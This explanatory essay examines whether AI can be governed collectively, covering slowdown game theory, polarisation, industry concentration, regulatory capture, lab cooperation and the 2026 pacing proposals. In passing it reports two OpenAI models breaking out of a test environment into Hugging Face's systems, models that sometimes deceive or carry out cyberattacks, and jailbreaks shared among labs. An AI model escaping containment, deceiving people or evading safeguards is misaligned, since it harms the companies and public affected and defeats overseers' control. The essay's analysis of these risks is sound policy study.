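# Whether AI can be governed collectively amid political polarisation and concentrated corporate power

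## What coordination, polarisation and concentrated power mean here

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns a few frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. A single company or government can achieve some of the aims of governance, but others need coordination, in which several actors adjust to one another's conduct to reach a result none could secure alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists coordination failure among its "risk amplifiers", along with competitive pressure, accidents and corporate indifference. According to the paper, coordination failure makes every other danger more likely and more severe, because people can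 agree that a problem exists and still fail to act on it together.

### Who would have to agree, and to what

One possible rule would bar companies from training a model beyond a fixed level of capability until outside assessors had checked its safeguards. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. Every company near the frontier would have to follow the rule, because one that carried on alone could take the others' customers. A voluntary promise would bind only the companies that made it. To bind every company in the United States, the rule would have to pass both chambers of Congress, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. An American law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the American and Chinese governments would eventually need an understanding as well.

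These bargains face different obstacles. Companies can see what their rivals release but not what their rivals are training, and competition law limits the agreements they can make. Parties in a legislature vote publicly and can trade one issue against another, but each may gain at the next election if the other has no achievements to campaign on. No court can enforce a deal between states, so they rely on inspection, reciprocity and threats.

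"Feasible" can mean that the parties can reach an agreement, that they will keep it, or that it is legitimate, meaning that the people it affects have good reason to accept how it was made. An agreement can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Five chief executives could quickly agree to slow AI development and then break the agreement within a month. If they kept it for years, a very small group would have decided, without a vote or any means of appeal, how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance. Including more people in the decision makes it more legitimate but usually makes agreement harder to reach.

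### A slowdown as a game

Game theory can describe the problem of keeping an agreement more precisely. Several labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab choosing.

| The lab's choice | Every rival slows | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 2.5 | 2 |

A lab does best when every lab slows and worst when it slows while a rival races. Let *p* be the chance that every rival slows. Slowing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Slowing is the better choice on average only if 1.5*p* is more than 1, which means *p* must exceed 2/3.

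No lab in this game gains by breaking a slowdown that the others are keeping to, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which every lab slows down and one in which every lab races. The labs do better when they all slow down, but doubt about whether the others will do so is enough to make them all race.

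Doubt also grows with the number of rivals. Suppose each rival slows with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. This is above the 67% threshold, so slowing is worth more than racing, 2.46 against 2.36. A fourth rival lowers the chance to 0.656, and racing is then worth more, 2.33 against 2.31, even though each company is as reliable as before. A lab with one rival needs to be only 67% sure that it will slow, while a lab with nine needs to be about 96% sure of each.

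The result of that calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labs decide independently. Labs read the same news and watch the same competitors. If they all respond to one event, such as a serious accident or a joint public announcement, their choices move together, and the chance that all of them slow down can stay close to 0.9 however many there are. The same dependence can also lead them all to race at once.

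If the payoff for racing while every rival slows rises from 2.5 to 4, perhaps because the lab that pulls ahead wins a lasting lead in the market, racing becomes worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Slowing is still worth 1 + 2*p*, so racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the lab believes about its rivals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if they all slowed. Trust no longer helps, because even a lab that is certain its rivals will slow does better by racing. Which game the real companies are playing depends on the size of the prize for pulling ahead, which they also have to guess.

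Verification helps in both games. In the first, it raises labs' confidence in their rivals. If inspections lift each rival's reliability from 0.9 to 0.95, a slowdown can survive with up to seven rivals instead of three. In the second, inspection helps only if the other labs credibly threaten to resume racing when they catch a violation. Suppose they can catch a racing lab early enough to start racing themselves, so that it ends up with 2 instead of 4. If they catch it with probability *d*, racing against labs that would otherwise slow is worth 4 − 2*d*. This falls below 3 once *d* is more than one half, so inspectors do not have to catch every violation.

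Having few companies and good monitoring makes both a slowdown and a cartel easier to maintain. Three companies that can watch one another's plans and punish whoever breaks an agreement are also well placed to keep prices high, and their customers have a lot of money at stake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 would have been about $600 million higher without price cuts and contractual discounts, and sees a possible sign of pressure from cheaper competitors. A joint slowdown limits what rivals offer for sale, so competition law bears on it however good the motive.

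### Divided politicians and divided voters

Polarisation affects how easily parties can reach a bargain and how long it lasts, but the word covers several things. One is partisan sorting, in which opinions on an issue line up with party membership. For example, suppose 60% of voters want a licensing rule for AI, and voters are split evenly between two parties. If 60% of each party's voters want the rule, opinion is unsorted. If 90% of one party's voters and 30% of the other's want it, opinion is sorted, though the national figure is still 60% and nobody needs to hold a more extreme view. But a legislator from the second party who backs the rule now has most of her party's voters against her.

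Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, regardless of how much the two sides disagree on policy. It can prevent a deal even when opinion does not divide along party lines, because a joint bill gives the other party a success. It also discourages legislators from cooperating, as doubt does the labs in the game above. A party has less reason to make concessions if it expects its opponents to repeal or underfund the compromise at the first chance.

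Both terms can describe voters or politicians, and the two groups may differ. Legislators answer to primary voters and donors as well as the wider electorate, and party leaders largely decide which bills come to a vote. A party can also take a position before most of its voters have one. So broad agreement on an AI rule in a poll is weak evidence that Congress can pass it, and we can't infer much about whether the public has split from a party-line vote.

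Some evidence shows how far apart the political class has moved in the research it uses. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Furnas and colleagues of the research used by congressional committees and think tanks, in which only 5% of the papers were cited by both parties' sides. The figure covers policy in general and does not measure division among voters. Still, people who share so little of their evidence will find it hard to agree on what a safeguard has to achieve.

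Scholars whom Tran and colleagues review also link deadlock in Congress to presidents' growing use of executive orders and agency rules, which need no majority. Orders can be issued and withdrawn quickly. In 2021 a Biden administration memorandum directed federal agencies to base their decisions on evidence and sound science. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with its own order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent research. Tran and colleagues see a common logic in the two texts, since both make evidence the foundation of policy. The memorandum was cancelled even though both administrations professed that principle, so an AI agreement that rests on a president's signature alone looks fragile.

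### How concentrated the industry is

Economic power is concentrated when a few firms or people control most of the money, computing power and expertise in a field. Anthropic is the easiest frontier company to measure, because it had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan reports. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and the first day's trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

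Anthropic's obligations are even larger relative to its revenue. Nolan puts its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that some $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is roughly $26 billion a quarter, about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company told investors that it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations.

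Bills of this size affect whether a company is willing to slow down. A company that is counting on rapid growth to pay its suppliers loses more by slowing than one without such commitments, and it loses most if it slows alone. The loss is reduced because a lab that stops training stronger models can still sell the ones it has, and those models take longer to go out of date if its rivals stop too. The commitments therefore make a slowdown much riskier for a company when only some of its rivals join than when all of them do.

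Ownership of computing power differs from ownership of the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power that manufacturers have sold since 2022. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

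OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta at probably under half. If the leading labs agreed to limit their use, a newcomer with enough money could in principle rent the capacity they left idle. Renting also puts a few cloud companies in a position to notice a very large training run, so an agreement that left them out would be harder to monitor.

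Fewer people can control a company than own it. Anthropic published its share structure in October 2026, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how it works. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each and together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost all shareholder decisions. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, pays them nothing, and keeps its share of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing a say over how the Class F share is voted. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses once the founders'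 joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Another single share, Class T, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board, and this power does not expire. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Google is also Anthropic's supplier and competitor. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from the day after the filing.

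The trust had four serving members at the time, so eleven people could together choose the whole board. This is an advantage for a slowdown, because a board that answers to eleven people can sign an agreement that outside shareholders would reject, and keep to it when the share price falls. The board still has to pay for its computing contracts. The public elected none of the eleven, although its safety is the stated reason for the arrangement.

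Anthropic's version is elaborate, but founders' control is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### How economic power reaches policy

A company's size matters more to governance when the company can influence the people who write the rules. Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules towards the interests of the industry they ought to govern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through an identifiable mechanism. This excludes bad laws that no company sought and good laws that companies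 successfully lobbied for. The definition is difficult to apply because, as they acknowledge, people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table combines their main counts with two from the published version, where they also report the figures for status and the media.

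| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem and the range of solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for experts and executives | 7 |
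| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or to officials | 4 |

These numbers measure what experts noticed, not how much each channel influenced policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many found its influence worryingly high.

The bottom row is the most out of date. In early 2024, donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, and one more expert expected them to become important. By the 2026 elections, AI companies and investors were financing super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Lobbying was already heavy when Wei and colleagues wrote: the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington had risen by 120% in a year, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

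Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why such efforts tend to be lopsided, using logic close to the arithmetic of the slowdown game. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise easily, while millions of voters who each have a little at stake cannot. Being few in number would help the labs keep a safety agreement, but it also helps them lobby against a safety law.

It is less clear whether companies would push for stricter or weaker rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His classic case is the incumbent that wants strict rules to keep newcomers out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that large technology companies will shape whatever legislators write, so legislators should avoid most new AI statutes and courts should apply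 the existing law of fraud, contract and injury instead. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, which is nearly the reverse of Stigler's case. If they are right, declining to pass new statutes may give the companies what they want.

Only three interviewees mentioned that companies might use regulation against competitors. One said AI developers were not yet seeking such protection because their products were not yet a commercial success. Anthropic's accounts show that this reason no longer holds. Another thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, and the spending commitments of 2026 strengthen that argument. Regulatory capture could make rules stricter or weaker, and a company may well want strict rules on one subject and none on another.

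Of the channels of corporate influence, the interviewees most stressed control of information and expertise. They described companies that warn officials of an arms race with China, offer their own voluntary safety policies as the template for regulation, and say little about their training data. In newer research that tests part of this account, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI and extracted the sources each commenter cited. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

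That is evidence against one form of information capture, in which a company gains influence by submitting a large volume of material to the formal record. It does not rule out the form that worried more of the interviewees, because public comments do not show what a company withheld or what its staff told officials privately. The researchers limit their conclusion to comments "alone", and they also review earlier work in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

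In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for signs of capture, using news coverage of large international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are good evidence of what companies do in public, but much weaker evidence that companies' influence changed a law. The definition that Wei and colleagues use requires a charge of capture to establish that change.

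Governments' dependence on the industry barely comes up in the 2024 interviews. Wei and colleagues mention investment in legislators' home districts in a footnote and add that no interviewee raised it. Drawing on international political economy, Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states want the power and wealth large companies bring, so they have a reason to rely on those companies and remove obstacles in their way. Her main precedent is the internet, where the United States chose to exploit its companies' dominance rather than agree rules with other states. This dependence can give a company influence without lobbying, because officials can work out for themselves what a data centre is worth to a district or a leading lab to a country.

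Reis's position paper does not test its theory, and the theory does not specify how strong the pull is in any given case. She looks to researchers and engineers inside the companies as a counterweight, because they are scarce enough to have bargaining power. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and it did. Reis notes signs that the large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from their staff.

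## What rival AI companies already do together

A lab in the slowdown game hesitates to slow down because it would fall behind if it did so alone. Frontier AI companies already cooperate on several problems where helping a rival carries little of that risk. Much of this work goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI also do some of this work directly with each other.

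### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta have since joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has not, and the Forum has no start-ups or Chinese developers among its members. Applicants must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and members' representatives make up the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's later account of its governance mentions only the members' board and an executive director.

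Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Anthropic alone took in that much roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies because the Forum prohibits lobbying. He still advised Congress to strengthen existing voluntary channels instead of creating new ones, which is a mild case of the agenda-setting that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

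The Frontier Model Forum's main achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They can also share details of people trying to steal or manipulate models, and report "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or operate without human control.

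Information about capabilities of concern matters most for any future slowdown, because a lab could use the channel to warn the others that an unreleased model had become dangerous. But sharing is voluntary, so a lab that stays silent may have nothing to report or may be withholding something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples, but no member's disclosure of what an unreleased model can do.

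Only member firms may see what the others share, though the Frontier Model Forum plans to try the arrangement with other frontier AI companies. Governments have no right to the information either. A Forum issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes briefings to officials as voluntary and "shaped by mutual agreement". The public knows the categories of information shared and a few examples, but not the terms of the agreement. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* says it is unclear how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all", because its full text isn't public.

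### Sharing information about copied models

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes adversarial when an outsider collects the outputs of a company's model on an industrial scale, against its terms of service. According to Meserole, the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the outsider then publishes the student's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and alter the model, and no company can cut off a user who misuses it.

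In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. The report relied on unnamed sources. Later testimony by Meserole suggests that the cooperation is narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that, because of competition law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

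Each AI company sees only the part of a copying campaign that reaches its own models. A copier that one company blocks can turn to another, and the resulting model competes with all of them. Useful clues to share include the accounts and networks that copiers use, their patterns of behaviour, and "hashed" prompts, which companies can compare without revealing the text.

A hypothetical example shows why sharing helps. Suppose a copier needs the outputs of any one of three comparable models, and each lab, working alone, has an independent 70% chance of stopping it. The chance that all three stop it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the copier succeeds about 66% of the time. Even if one lab had perfect defences, the copier would have a 51% chance of getting what it needed from at least one of the other two.

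Now suppose one lab tells the other two what it knows and gets nothing back. If their chances of stopping the copier rise to 80% each, the copier's chance of success falls to 55%. If all three share and each reaches 90%, it falls to 27%. In this example a lab gains by sharing even if its rivals don't, so it doesn't need to trust them as it would in a slowdown. The gain would disappear only if sharing harmed the lab in some other way, for instance by exposing it to a lawsuit.

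The companies clearly want to stop distillation, but the size of the threat is less certain. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to between four and six. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a smaller change when it compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of models whose weights anyone can download. It estimated that the gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither figure separates the effect of distillation from the progress that Chinese developers made by themselves.

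Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about distillation campaigns in early 2026. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. The public can't tell what the three companies have since told one another, or whether sharing that information has stopped any campaigns.

### Testing each other's models

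In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed, including invented facts and misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend).

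Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse when testers simulated attempts to misuse them. A company has little commercial reason to announce that a competitor's model beat its own, so the o3 result is some evidence that the testing was honest.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already available to the public, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) noted. The tests could reveal faults for the companies to correct, but they came too late to delay a release. Each company also learned little about what its rival was training next.

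Competition law may explain why the companies went no further. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, cites a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased systems. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how labs can collaborate on safety standards. But even without competition law, the companies would have had a reason to stop there, because a rival with access to an unreleased model would see how far ahead its developer was and perhaps where it was weak.

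### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The companies' most consequential joint disclosure concerned unreleased models, though neither company showed the public what its model had found. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods should withstand a quantum computer powerful enough to break much of today's encryption, if anyone built one.

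Eight companies backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026): Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two-sentence statement sets no deadline for any of them.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They also said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they acted.

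Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or explained whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic had confused matters by publishing separate research on theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms.

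The companies announced that they had moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

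Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch. It had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the public still has to take the word of intelligence agencies and the two companies.

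Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that someone had briefed his firm on "something" and that he could not give all the details. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. Those methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Johnson describes online speculation that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable.

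Secrecy gives defenders time to replace weak systems before attackers learn where to look. That time may be short, since two labs found such weaknesses separately and others could do the same. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Experts could then say how serious the problem is without publishing how to exploit it.

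### Where the cooperation stops

In all these cases except the joint testing, the rivals were dealing with a danger from outside their group, and none had to give up a lead to help. A larger alliance followed the same pattern in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories called for "collective action" to secure critical infrastructure.

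However, these dangers come partly from the companies themselves. Some of the hackers use the companies' own models, distillation spreads abilities the companies created, and their unreleased models exposed the weaknesses in cryptography. The companies could reduce all three dangers by limiting what they build or sell, but that kind of cooperation would require them to give something up.

The new cryptography safeguards come closest to that. Two competitors simultaneously announced the same kind of limit on their products, and also applied it to models they use internally. But the limit covers one narrow use and probably loses them few customers, and each company judges its own compliance. The Forum's published accounts of its sharing agreement mention no duty to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

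Stronger restraints have come from companies acting separately or from the government. Anthropic limited the preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The government later put export controls on Mythos and Fable for 18 days, according to Just Security. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has also halted the labs' AI cryptography research. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had defended such research as "best practice" and endorsed the argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries.

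The limits of cooperation between the companies are clearest with distillation. Releasing a new model only to trusted customers at first would make it harder to copy, but if several labs had comparable models, they would all have to do this for it to work. Each would then give up sales, and the arrangement could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. The Just Security article blames mainly the law for the lack of such cooperation, though it concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors helped develop a legislative proposal to relax the law, so they have a stake in that explanation. The companies also benefit from it, because legal risk is a more respectable reason than lost revenue for refusing to hold back a product.

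Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body may provide a better test of collective governance, but its standards would restrain the companies only if they sometimes required a member to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

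## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In the second half of 2026, people at the frontier companies began to propose cooperation that would require sacrifices from their employers. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

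The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The statement did not bind their employers, but it carried more weight than an ordinary staff petition because people this senior have some say over how fast their companies train models.

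One of their main fears was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Experts told Nolan that the labs were turning to Washington because a company that slows alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, as in the slowdown game. The labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would make it possible to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

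### Amodei's three steps

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in also persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage.

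Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models sometimes do these things, and researchers can investigate why. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. Companies would keep training models in the meantime, but they would take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

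Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei names METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, as a possible evaluator, and compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

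Evaluators of this kind could give the labs in the slowdown game information they lack about what their rivals are training. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they did not test any unreleased ones. An outside evaluator working inside both companies could confirm to each that the other was keeping its word, without giving either company access to the other's models.

The next step is coordination within democracies, where frontier companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could hold safety talks.

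The last is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement that every country's developers must test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

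Anthropic can admit evaluators to its offices without anyone else's agreement, but measures that would slow the whole industry depend on its competitors, Washington or Beijing. Its only unilateral commitment was therefore to let outsiders observe it, which does not commit it to slowing down.

### What the rivals promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, probably replied to Amodei's call within hours. Constantin says he replied "a day after", but that article is dated Saturday 12 September, the same day that both it and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, give for Amodei's essay. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, called embedded evaluators a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same. He added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which does not commit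 SpaceXAI to any action.

According to ABC News, Altman also said that he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of safety work inside one company, since OpenAI can admit evaluators or delay a model whenever it likes, and competition law does not excuse a failure to do so. His remark does not settle whether rivals may lawfully agree on a joint limit, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would change the odds in the slowdown game.

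The companies' plans to sell shares worked against a slowdown. OpenAI said it would put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, but Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November. President Trump opposed the idea of a slowdown, and the White House had encouraged the AI race because it does not want to lose the American lead over China.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

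- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. Anthropic has long supported this for models on sale.
- Developers' models and practices would undergo testing and auditing.
- Frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic now does voluntarily.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would provide for pacing the frontier of AI more generally.

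Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they followed every AI rule. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions. These positions are relevant to Amodei's motives because a company looking for light regulation would usually want one federal law that overrides the states and protects anyone who obeys it from lawsuits.

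By the time of the second essay, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had backed similar steps across the industry in an accord with the labs. Amodei describes Anthropic's other voluntary measures as first steps towards the five principles, which the company hopes to formalise. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

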